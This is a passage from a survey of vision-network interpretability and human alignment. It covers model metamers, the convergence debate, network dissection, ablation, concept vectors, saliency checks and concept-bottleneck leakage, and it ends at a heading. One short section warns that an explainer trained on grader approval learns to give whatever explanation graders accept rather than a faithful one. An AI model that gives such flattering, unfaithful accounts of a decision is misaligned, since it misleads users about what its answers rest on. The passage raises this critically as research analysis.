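The best match with people always came at a value of α between the extremes. However, several of these benchmarks require a label, which a network with α = 1 has never learned to give, so it was almost bound to do badly on them. Chang Ortega and colleagues call its shape score unreliable for this reason. The more informative result is that some modelling of pictures improved on predicting labels alone, with the same network design and training data.

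The experiment was small by current standards. It used a Wide ResNet, a convolutional design from 2016. For ImageNet, the networks trained on pictures compressed by an existing autoencoder, because training on the full pictures would have taken too much computing power. The autoencoder alone matched people less well than the mixed networks did, so it doesn't explain their advantage. On error consistency, even the best mix remained below large image generators such as Imagen. The best α varied from 0.3 to 0.8, and the researchers say their explanations for this still need testing.

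None of the six benchmarks tests broad groupings, such as whether a lizard belongs with a dog or a fern. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which image generators matched people's odd-one-out choices no better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Training a network to generate images may therefore make its perception more human-like without correcting its broad groupings.

### Pictures that only the network confuses

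Similarity tests use photographs of recognisable things, so they can miss large differences on other kinds of images. Vision scientists call two lights metamers if they mix wavelengths differently but look the same colour to a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for metamers of networks, which are different pictures that produce nearly the same representation.

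To make a model metamer, researchers started with random noise and a photograph of, say, a cat. They kept the network's weights fixed while a program adjusted the noise until one layer's representation of it closely matched that of the photograph. Every later layer then gives nearly the same result for both pictures, including the label, even though the pictures look different to people. An adversarial example is the reverse, since it looks unchanged to people but changes the network's result.

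If a network ignored only what people ignore when they recognise a cat, people should recognise the metamer as a cat too. Feather and colleagues showed people metamers from ten standard vision networks and asked them to choose among 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early layers fairly well, but did little better than guessing on those from the last layers. Many of the last-layer metamers looked like noise, though the networks still classified them the same way as the original photographs.

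Training without labels didn't remove the problem, so labels can't be the whole cause here either. Training on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of paintings, which makes networks rely more on shape, also didn't remove it. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. Training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones didn't have this benefit.

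A network's metamers were also hard for other networks to recognise, and those that other networks could recognise tended to be the ones people could too. Each network therefore seems insensitive to some differences that both people and other networks detect. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, finding that pictures made by matching the late layers of several networks at once could look natural and recognisable.

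How unusual the pictures look depends partly on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different method to find pictures that a late layer treats alike. These pictures differed from the originals even more than the metamers did, yet other networks recognised them much more often. The study tested recognition only in networks, so it doesn't show that people would do equally well. *MAME*, which used people's responses to guide the search, found that people and networks agreed better on high-level features than on low-level ones. That seems to conflict with Feather and colleagues' results, in which the late layers were the least human-like.

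Metamers show that a network can represent a photograph of a cat and a patch of noise almost identically. In an odd-one-out test with the photograph, its noise metamer and a second cat, the network would pair the first cat with the noise. Such images hardly ever occur in ordinary data, so a network can have this flaw and still match people's groupings of photographs very well. Training barely constrains how the network represents noise.

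### Do models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis because, in their view, the networks are approaching a shared model of the reality behind their data. If people's representations reflect the same reality, better models might group things as people do without training on human judgements.

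The main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, the researchers found its 10 nearest neighbours in a vision model's representations, and did the same for its caption in a language model's. They then calculated

shared neighbours / 10,

and averaged the result over all the pictures. A score of 1 would mean that both models always gave the same neighbours, and chance would give about 0.01. More capable language models tended to agree better with vision models.

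Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger models can appear more alike than they are. Larger models usually have longer representations, and some measures then give a positive score even when the representations are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers often report the best match between any two layers, so a deeper model has more chances of a high score by luck.

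To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and calculated the scores again. If s is the real score and t is a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

(s − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if s is below t. For example, a score of 0.30 looks substantial, but if shuffled pairs often reach 0.25, the corrected score is only 0.07.

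The correction removed most of the evidence from measures that compare the whole arrangement of the pictures. For one of these, linear CKA, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched vision models more closely in which pictures were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other.

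In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even this agreement is coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may simply be the only other car. With millions of pictures, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When they compared one vision model with one language model, the share of common neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 picture-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Two vision models continued to agree with each other as the collection grew.

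Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues find that vision models are weak on broad groups. Both findings can be true, because two models can agree that cars belong near other cars without agreeing on whether cars belong nearer to aeroplanes or to lizards. Koepke and colleagues also found much less agreement on the overall arrangement than on the categories.

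Whether models converge depends on what counts as the same representation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealised Platonic hypothesis implies matching distances, which a count of shared neighbours doesn't test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes problems with both very loose and very strict standards. Almost any two models will match perfectly if any reversible linear transformation is allowed and each picture's representation has at least as many numbers as there are pictures. If all distances have to be equal, models of different designs will generally fail to match.

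Comparisons with people also depend on whether we use a model's original distances or transform them first. SigLIP's original distances match human judgements poorly for broad groups. After a linear transformation, SigLIP agrees with the majority more often than one person agrees with the others. Both results are correct, but finding the transformation took millions of human judgements.

Human judgements can also make models more alike. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* measured how much of each network's structure other networks share, and found that AligNet training increased that amount in eight of nine cases. Size alone did not have a comparable effect on the three classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, since the largest matched people least on broad groups.

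## Searching a network for human concepts

A network could match people's labels and groupings without containing anything that corresponds to "whisker" or "ear". Freiesleben proposes two tests for whether part of a network represents a concept. The activity test requires the part to be active when the concept is present. The removal test requires that removing or altering the part changes the role the concept plays in the network's predictions.

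A part can pass one test and fail the other. A number in some layer might rise whenever a picture contains whiskers, and so pass the activity test, even though no later layer uses it and removing it wouldn't change the network's answers. Removing another number might make the network less accurate on cats, but if that number responds to carpets, it doesn't represent whiskers.

The part can be more than a single neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as anything that yields one number for each input, including a weighted sum of many neurons. In convolutional networks, researchers usually treat a whole channel as one unit. A channel applies the same weights at every position, so it also produces a map of where in the picture it is active.

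### Pictures that excite a unit

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, is a search for the picture that makes a unit as active as possible. A program adjusts the picture as it would to make an adversarial example, but aims to raise the unit's activity instead of the probability of a label. A person then has to say what the picture shows.

Some of these pictures look like dog heads or wheels, but Freiesleben points out that they depend heavily on the starting image, the exact goal and chance. Chris Olah and colleagues ran the method three times on one unit and got shapes that people might see as cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. They call such a unit polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Freiesleben doubts that a few unrepresentative pictures can establish any meaning. People also tend to find familiar objects in strange images, and may overlook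 a fine texture that activates the unit just as much. The method suggests what to look for in an activity test, but it can't show whether the network uses what the unit detects.

*Zoom In* traces the connections between units and describes "circuits", which are groups of units together with the weights that connect them. In one circuit, a unit for dog heads takes input from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and in another, a unit for cars takes input from units for wheels and windows. *Curve Detectors* reports that every vision model its researchers had explored in detail contained neurons that detect curves.

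The dog-head circuit is very close to the reasons a person would give. The weights between its units are part of the network's actual computation, unlike a list of reasons written afterwards. But the names of the units are based largely on feature visualisation, so the account is only as accurate as those names. The circuit also doesn't show how much the final label depends on the dog-head unit, or how much that unit depends on inputs nobody has named.

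### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the person's impression with a score. They combined several sets of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours, mostly marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the 0.5% of positions across all the pictures where it was most active. If M is this active region and L is the region labelled with a concept, the overlap score is

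|M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

which is the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one of them, with each area added up over the pictures.

Suppose a unit's active region covers 500 pixels, the label "ear" covers 600, and the two overlap on 300. Together they cover 500 + 600 − 300 = 800 pixels, so the score is 300/800, or 0.375. This is higher than the best example Freiesleben found in the paper, about 0.30. Bau and colleagues named each unit after its highest-scoring concept and called the unit a detector if that score was above 0.04.

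Freiesleben objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and that the paper doesn't explain it. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold doesn't affect the networks' ranking, but they don't say why they chose 0.04.

A score near the threshold is hard to interpret because very different patterns of activity can produce it. If only 43 of the unit's 500 active pixels lie on ears, its score for "ear" is 43/1,057, or 0.041, even though more than 90% of the active region lies off the ears. If all 500 lie on cats, its score for "cat" is still only 500/12,000, or 0.042, because the label "cat" covers 12,000 pixels.

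A unit can therefore detect a concept well despite a low score, as Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They examined a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts. One unit scored only 0.09 for "airplane", but its activity alone separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (guessing would give 50%). None of the network's training labels named an airplane as an object.

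The unit clearly tracks airplanes, but it isn't specific to them. If it were wrong equally often about airplanes and other things, and were given one picture from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would flag about 144 pictures of other things along with the two of airplanes.

People looked at the picture regions that most strongly activated AlexNet's units and judged whether names for those units fit. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the names produced by network dissection and 91% of those written by other people. In the first layer, which mostly responds to colours and textures, they accepted 37% and 82% respectively. These figures cover only units that people had already been able to describe.

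Freiesleben also writes that only a small fraction of ResNet's units passed the threshold. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, gives higher counts than this suggests. In a ResNet trained on scenes, 774 of the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer were object detectors, covering 84 kinds of object. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, 858 were, covering 75 kinds. About four in ten units therefore passed as object detectors, not counting any that matched parts, textures or colours.

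His point about duplication is stronger. He reports that up to 37 of ResNet's units matched "airplane", and Zhou and colleagues found that airplane detectors were the most common kind in the network trained on scenes, which had about nine detectors on average for each kind of object. If the network represents airplanes at all, it seems to use many units together.

### Removing units

Network dissection covers only the activity test. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) added the removal test in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, setting one unit's weights to zero at a time. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

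Removing any single unit lowered the network's overall accuracy by no more than one point. But for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points. The largest drop was 50 points, for waterfalls, after the removal of a unit that responded to them.

Freiesleben finds these results unconvincing. He puts the average loss for a class at around 8%, and expects that even removing all 37 airplane units would do little to harm how well ResNet recognizes airplanes. But removing several units at once does far more damage than removing one. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ten units that mattered most to a class, its accuracy fell by more than 40 points on average, whereas removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

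Bau and colleagues found an even sharper effect in 2020 when they removed the four units that mattered most to the label "ski resort". These units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the effect of removing more of the 512 units in that layer.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
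|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The other scenes gave similar results. Removing a scene's 20 most important units left the network with an average accuracy of 53.0% at distinguishing that scene from the others.

These results cast doubt on Freiesleben's prediction about the airplane units but don't refute it. The researchers chose the 20 units because removing them lowered the network's accuracy on the class, not because dissection had matched them with a concept. The experiment shows that the network relies mostly on a few units to recognize each type of scene, and some of those units may not match any concept that people have a name for.

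Bau and colleagues chose units by concept in an experiment on an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. This one generated pictures of churches. They ranked the units in one layer by their overlap with trees and removed the top 20. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had stood in front of them.

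This is the best evidence in these studies that units can pass both tests. The 20 units were active where trees appeared, and removing them mainly affected trees. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also contribute. Freiesleben expects generative models to represent concepts better than classifiers do, because generating a scene requires a richer set of concepts than labelling one. The bed unit is the closest equivalent in a classifier, since removing it mainly hurt the classification of scenes that contain beds.

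### Directions instead of units

A network might also represent a concept by a direction in its representation space that doesn't correspond to any single unit. In 2017, Bau and colleagues compared units with other directions by randomly rotating the outputs of 256 AlexNet units. This made each new output a weighted sum of all the old ones but kept the distances between pictures the same. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the original units match human concepts much better than random directions do.

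The network doesn't need this alignment between units and concepts to classify well, because a later layer can undo a rotation of the representation. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, retrained AlexNet's later layers on a rotated representation and got 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. A search of single units could therefore find many concepts in one network and few in another, even if both use the same information.

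Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoid this problem by searching for a direction. Researchers collect pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and others that don't. They run both groups through the network and record one layer's representation of each picture. A simple classifier then learns a flat boundary between the groups, and the direction at right angles to the boundary becomes the concept vector v. If h is the layer's representation of a new picture and s is the score that the rest of the network computes for a label, the effect of a small step ε towards the concept is

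s(h + εv) − s(h).

A positive result for "zebra" means that moving the representation towards stripes makes the network more inclined to answer "zebra".

The method includes a version of both tests. The direction has to separate pictures with the concept from those without it, and a change in that direction has to affect the label. In Freiesleben's summary, Kim and colleagues found that colours such as red affected the label "fire engine", and that one network associated aprons with women. He takes such results as evidence that networks learn some human concepts.

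Researchers can't easily tell which concept the vector stands for. If basketballs are the only orange objects among the example pictures, a vector meant for "basketball" may stand for "orange" instead. Researchers also need to test the boundary on new pictures, because when a layer has more numbers than there are examples, some boundary will almost always separate the two groups, even if the pictures were assigned at random.

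### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will respond to only one thing, unlike the unit that seemed to respond to cats, cars and bees. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, trained one on an intermediate layer of CLIP, using ImageNet pictures. If z is the layer's list of numbers for one patch of a picture, the autoencoder computes a longer list

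f = max(0, Az),

which sets every negative result to zero, and then tries to reconstruct z as Bf. Training adjusts the tables of weights A and B to minimise

‖z − Bf‖² + λ × (the sum of the numbers in f).

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in the dictionary, so the loss is lowest when the autoencoder describes each patch accurately with a few active entries. A larger λ makes it use fewer entries. If z has 1,024 numbers and the dictionary is 32 times as large, f has 32,768 entries. Most researchers call these entries features, but an entry doesn't have to affect the model's answers, so it may not be a feature in the sense used here.

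Researchers don't have to list the concepts in advance. Choi and Lim collected the pictures that activated each entry most and had GPT-4o describe what the pictures had in common. They report that the entries predicted human labels for objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions better than captions from two vision-language models did. This result is good evidence for the activity test.

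Choi and Lim also measured which entries mattered to a class. For a leatherback turtle, they might cover the region where an entry for the shell is active and check how well CLIP matches the picture to the class name. Suppose the match is 0.30 for the whole picture, 0.20 without the shell and 0.27 for the shell alone. The shell's necessity is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and its sufficiency is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9. They averaged the two scores and treated an entry as essential if the result was well above the average for that class. Other entries that are common in the class may point to a bias in the dataset. For instance, about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback turtles show them on beaches and only 15% underwater.

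This procedure resembles the removal test, but it alters the picture instead of the network. Covering the shell also hides everything else in that region, including fine textures that other entries may record. The procedure can therefore show that CLIP depends on that part of the picture, but not that it uses that entry. To test the entry itself, researchers would have to set it to zero, rebuild the representation and pass the result to CLIP's later layers. Choi and Lim's method doesn't need that step because its purpose is to describe datasets.

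### Patterns without names

All of these methods rely on words that people already have. Network dissection can return only one of its 1,197 names. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a unit for something hard to name, such as the corner of a room. It might also miss a unit for the legs of wooden stools, because that unit would cover too little of the region labelled "chair". Concept activation vectors require someone to choose the example pictures, so they can't reveal a concept that nobody has thought of.

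Sometimes a unit gets the nearest available word instead. Researchers who studied the early layers of GoogLeNet by hand found a unit that appears to detect whiskers pointing left, but its closest match in network dissection was "cat". The network therefore seems to contain something like part of the concept "whisker", under the wrong name. This doesn't show whether the network's labels depend on that unit. Another GoogLeNet unit responded to white ellipsoids as well as jets. The name can also depend on the cutoff for activity. At the usual cutoff, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but both matched "brown" when Zhou and colleagues lowered the cutoff to include more of each unit's weaker activity.

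Predictive patterns that people don't use are even harder to find this way, since they have neither a name nor a labelled region. A sparse autoencoder could have an entry for a texture a few pixels wide that is common in dogs' coats. But if all the pictures that activate it most strongly show dogs, GPT-4o will probably describe it as "dog". A long list of named units shows that many human concepts have a counterpart in the network, but it doesn't measure what share of the network's features people would recognise.

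### Stand-ins for concepts

Even a correctly named unit may not be a concept. The philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2023 that neural networks develop "functional concept proxies" instead. Freiesleben describes these as representations that function like a concept in some contexts but lack its meaning and its relations to other concepts. Boge also thinks that networks may contain proxies for scientific concepts that people have not yet formed.

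An adversarial example from Bau and colleagues' 2020 study shows that a unit can stand in for a human concept on one set of pictures but fail the activity test on another. They altered a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that it looked the same to people, but VGG-16 labelled it a bedroom. Inside the network, the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, sofas and people's heads became more active in places where the picture showed none of these things. On ordinary photographs, the bed units do much of what the concept "bed" would do, but here they responded to a faint pattern on a ski slope.

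The generator of church pictures is a harder case for Boge's view, because its units reflect some relations between things. Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at different positions in 10,000 pictures. Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in trees or the sky. Their size and style also suited the building. The generator had learned where doors belong and what they look like there, which is part of what people know about doors. People also know that a door opens and that someone can walk through it, but the experiment did not test for this.

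## Explaining a classifier's decision in human terms

Most users of a classifier can't inspect its units, so they depend on whatever explanation comes with the answer. An explanation is convincing if people accept it, and faithful if it names what the model's answer depended on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires explanations that mark parts of a picture to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others.

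Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" because of fine patterns in the fur, but the explanation shown to users is "it has whiskers". Most users will be satisfied because they would give the same reason, and they will wrongly conclude that the label depended on the whiskers.

### Training a model to give reasons

Engineers could collect the reasons people write for their labels and train a model to produce similar ones. As with labels, the model does best by predicting what people would write, which doesn't depend on the classifier. It would therefore give the same explanation for a classifier that relies on whiskers as for one that relies on the coat, and for most cats that explanation would mention whiskers.

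Asking people to grade the explanations doesn't help if the graders see only the picture, the label and the text. The model then does best as an evaluation simulator, giving whatever explanation the graders would judge correct. Using a second model to describe the classifier has a similar weakness. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does It Look There?* that using models such as GPT or CLIP this way makes explanations less faithful, because the second model may add things that have no basis in the classifier.

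A better reward would come from experiments on the classifier, such as removing the whiskers to see whether the answer changes.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the answer. If S(x) is the model's score for a label and xᵢ is one colour value in the picture, the simplest kind of map shows the gradient,

∂S/∂xᵢ,

which is how fast the score changes as that value changes. Some methods multiply the gradient by the colour value itself. Another, GradCAM, uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer.

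In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back, and made a new map at each stage. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM maps stayed the same however much of the network was random.

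The unchanging maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. These two methods would draw the outline of a bird even for a network that had learned nothing about birds, yet people may well accept that outline as an explanation for the label "bird".

Some of the other maps were also misleading to look at. When the method multiplied the gradient by the picture, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The map had changed a great deal, and many pixels that had counted for the label now counted against it, but the bird was still visible because the method multiplies by the picture. On a handwritten digit with a black background, every background value is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit stays visible.

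A method that fails this test doesn't explain the model, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass and still be uninformative. Results for newer methods vary. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) divides a bird classifier's score into contributions from parts of the picture and pairs of parts. Randomising some of the weights lowered the classifier's accuracy from 92.0% to 1.5%, and the new contributions had a rank correlation of 0 with the old ones. Randomising a network's last three layers left the maps from a method in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) almost unchanged, although the paper notes that this kind of test has critics.

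Researchers can also hide the regions that a map ranks highest and measure how much the model's confidence falls. This is closer to what users want to know, but according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the results depend on the size of the hidden pieces and what replaces them.

Even a faithful saliency map shows only where in the image the evidence is. A bright patch on a cat's muzzle could mean that the model uses the whiskers or a fine texture in the fur around them. Users have to guess which, and whiskers are the obvious guess.

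### How people read a heat map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed that people expect an AI system to judge as they do, and interpret a heat map by comparing it with the one they would draw themselves. In their theory, the probability that people give to the AI having chosen label c, after seeing the map, is proportional to

P(c) × exp(−λ(1 − s)),

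where P(c) is the probability they gave it before seeing the map, s is the similarity between the map and the one they would draw for c, and λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a sofa, and people think there is a 70% chance that the classifier answered "cat" and a 30% chance that it answered "sofa". The map's similarity to the one they would draw is 0.4 for "cat" and 0.9 for "sofa". If λ is 3, the map multiplies the odds of "sofa" by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which raises the probability of "sofa" from 30% to 66%.

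The researchers tested the theory with 89 photographs, of which a ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants had to say which of two labels the network had given. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another of 46 also saw heat maps. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people marked the regions they thought were important for each label.

Without maps, people expected the network to be right 73% of the time, though it was right on only 34% of these photographs. The maps made people's predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate where the network was wrong, and slightly less accurate where it was right. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the network's answer less accurately with the map than without it.

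The theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's accuracy on each photograph. Part of this correlation comes from the photographs themselves, because the theory starts from the first group's answers. But the theory did better than a version that ignored the maps, so the comparison with people's own drawings seems to matter.

The formula does not depend on whether the map is faithful. A map that resembles the one people would draw for "cat" will strengthen their belief that the network answered "cat", even if the method that produced the map would highlight the same regions for a random network.

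### Lists of concepts

A list of concepts can identify the evidence that a heat map only locates. To make such a list, researchers run the model on a probe dataset, a set of pictures in which labellers have marked concepts, and look for concepts that correlate with the model's answers. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which 37 concepts explain the answer "bedroom", with weights such as +4.2 for "bed", −1.5 for "coffee table" and +1.3 for "sky".

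Explaining the same scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, produced very different lists of concepts. For ice hockey arenas, ADE20k gave "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard", while Pascal gave "plaything" and "road". Network dissection also gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the dataset. The two datasets' vectors for the same concept pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078 (1 would mean the same direction), although each set of vectors recognised its concepts fairly well. The classifier never changed, so these differences must come from the probe pictures. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

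The concepts in an explanation are often harder to recognise than the class they explain. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 43.3 for "bathroom", while detectors for the five concepts in its explanation scored 39.9 for "toilet", 18.8 for "shower", and less for "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door". This makes it doubtful that the classifier recognises bathrooms by first recognising these objects. But the comparison is uneven, because the concept detectors were only simple models on top of another network's representation.

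Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to find out how many concepts people can use. Participants marked which concepts they saw in a picture, which changed a score for each of four labels. They then predicted which label the model had given. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each label instead of concepts.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
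|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct predictions of the model's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers used only pictures for which the correct concepts gave the model's answer the highest score, so anyone who marked every concept correctly could have predicted every answer. People made mistakes about the concepts, which removed most of the advantage over example pictures. When asked how long a list they would prefer, 82% of people chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Existing methods use between 112 and 1,197 concepts.

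A concept can also be a poor match for the picture it is meant to explain. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people notice. She showed 33 people photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" and five snippets from other pictures that supposedly showed what an AI had seen. There was no AI, and Müller had put the snippets together by hand. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. The table describes the snippets for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, but the ratings are averages over six such situations.

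| What the snippets showed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| People doing various things on the tracks | 54.8 |
| People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Participants clearly noticed when the snippets were no longer connected to the tracks. Müller had expected them to give the AI credit for snippets showing various actions on the tracks, since these could indicate that it had learned what makes the situation dangerous. But participants rated these snippets no higher than ones that all showed the same wrong action.

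The ratings also depended heavily on the verdict. Participants who agreed that a situation was dangerous gave an average of 44.3 even when the snippets were irrelevant, while those who disagreed gave 40.7 even when the snippets matched precisely. This was reasonable, since participants were rating the AI's whole performance, but it makes such ratings a poor measure of the explanation. They also can't measure faithfulness here, because there was no model for the snippets to be faithful to.

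### Models that decide through concepts

The methods described so far try to explain a network after training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) proposed making the explanation part of the model. One network gives each picture a score for every concept on a list, such as "black wings", and a second predicts the label from those scores alone. The researchers tested this on knee X-rays and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Users can also correct the scores. If a radiologist corrects the score for a bone spur that the model missed, the diagnosis may change.

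In such a model, the explanation "it has whiskers" may not be faithful even though the label depends on the whisker score, because that score may not depend on the whiskers.

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, and their model still confidently predicted concepts that described the bill. When they removed the whole head, it still predicted two of those concepts. They also trained a model on artificial pictures in which a ring and a many-sided ball always appeared together. When the two shapes appeared independently, the model was right about the ring in 99.5% of pictures and about the ball in 43.1%. It had apparently learned to detect the ring and used it to predict both.

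A concept score can also carry information about the label that the concept doesn't contain, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained a network to score each remaining digit on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The right answer to both was always no, so the concepts couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. A second network still told them apart with 69% accuracy from the two scores, compared with 50% for guessing.

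This works because the scores are graded rather than yes or no. One digit might score 0.02 for "is a 4" and another 0.001, and the difference gives some information about their shapes. Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't fully solve the problem, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the digits.

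*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced a measure of this problem. As *CBM-Bench* (2026) defines it, the leakage of one concept is

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the model's score for the concept, c is the correct concept label, y is the class and H(y) is the entropy of the classes. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the digits, c is always "no", so I(c; y) is zero and everything that the score reveals about y is leakage.

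Low leakage doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and only 0.002 for another design, ECBM, but ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. More encouragingly, the new design in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) showed no sign of leakage in two tests, including one that retrained it on shuffled concept labels.

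### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bird photographs to measure how much accuracy the concepts can account for. The researchers trained classifiers only on the concepts that labellers had marked for each photograph, and the best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time. A standard concept bottleneck model reached 72.6%. A concept embedding model, which passes on a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single score, reached 76.9%.

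The 37.5% is not a strict limit. Only one labeller marked each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a yes-or-no mark leaves out shades of colour that a network could use. But part of the gap comes from how researchers usually train these models. They give every photograph of a species the same concepts, chosen by majority vote, even if the bird's legs or tail are out of sight. The shared labels agree with the marks for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet both models matched the shared labels about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can do this only by using other cues to the species to predict concepts that aren't visible.

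They then used BagNets to limit each concept score to a small patch of the picture, and measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores.

| Area available to each concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

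Some concepts are too large to fit in a small patch, so part of the fall in species accuracy comes from worse recognition of the concepts. But with patches of 33 pixels, concept accuracy fell by only about five points, while species accuracy fell by 29. Most of the information about species in the scores therefore seems to have come from outside the patch. The researchers acknowledge that changing the network may have had other effects.

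Even with small patches, the scores for a bird's body, wings and tail depended mainly on its head with the shared labels. The head is a very good guide to the species. Training on the marks for individual photographs reduced this problem.

The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of these cases, so a user would see a different answer with almost the same reasons.

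### Keeping to human concepts

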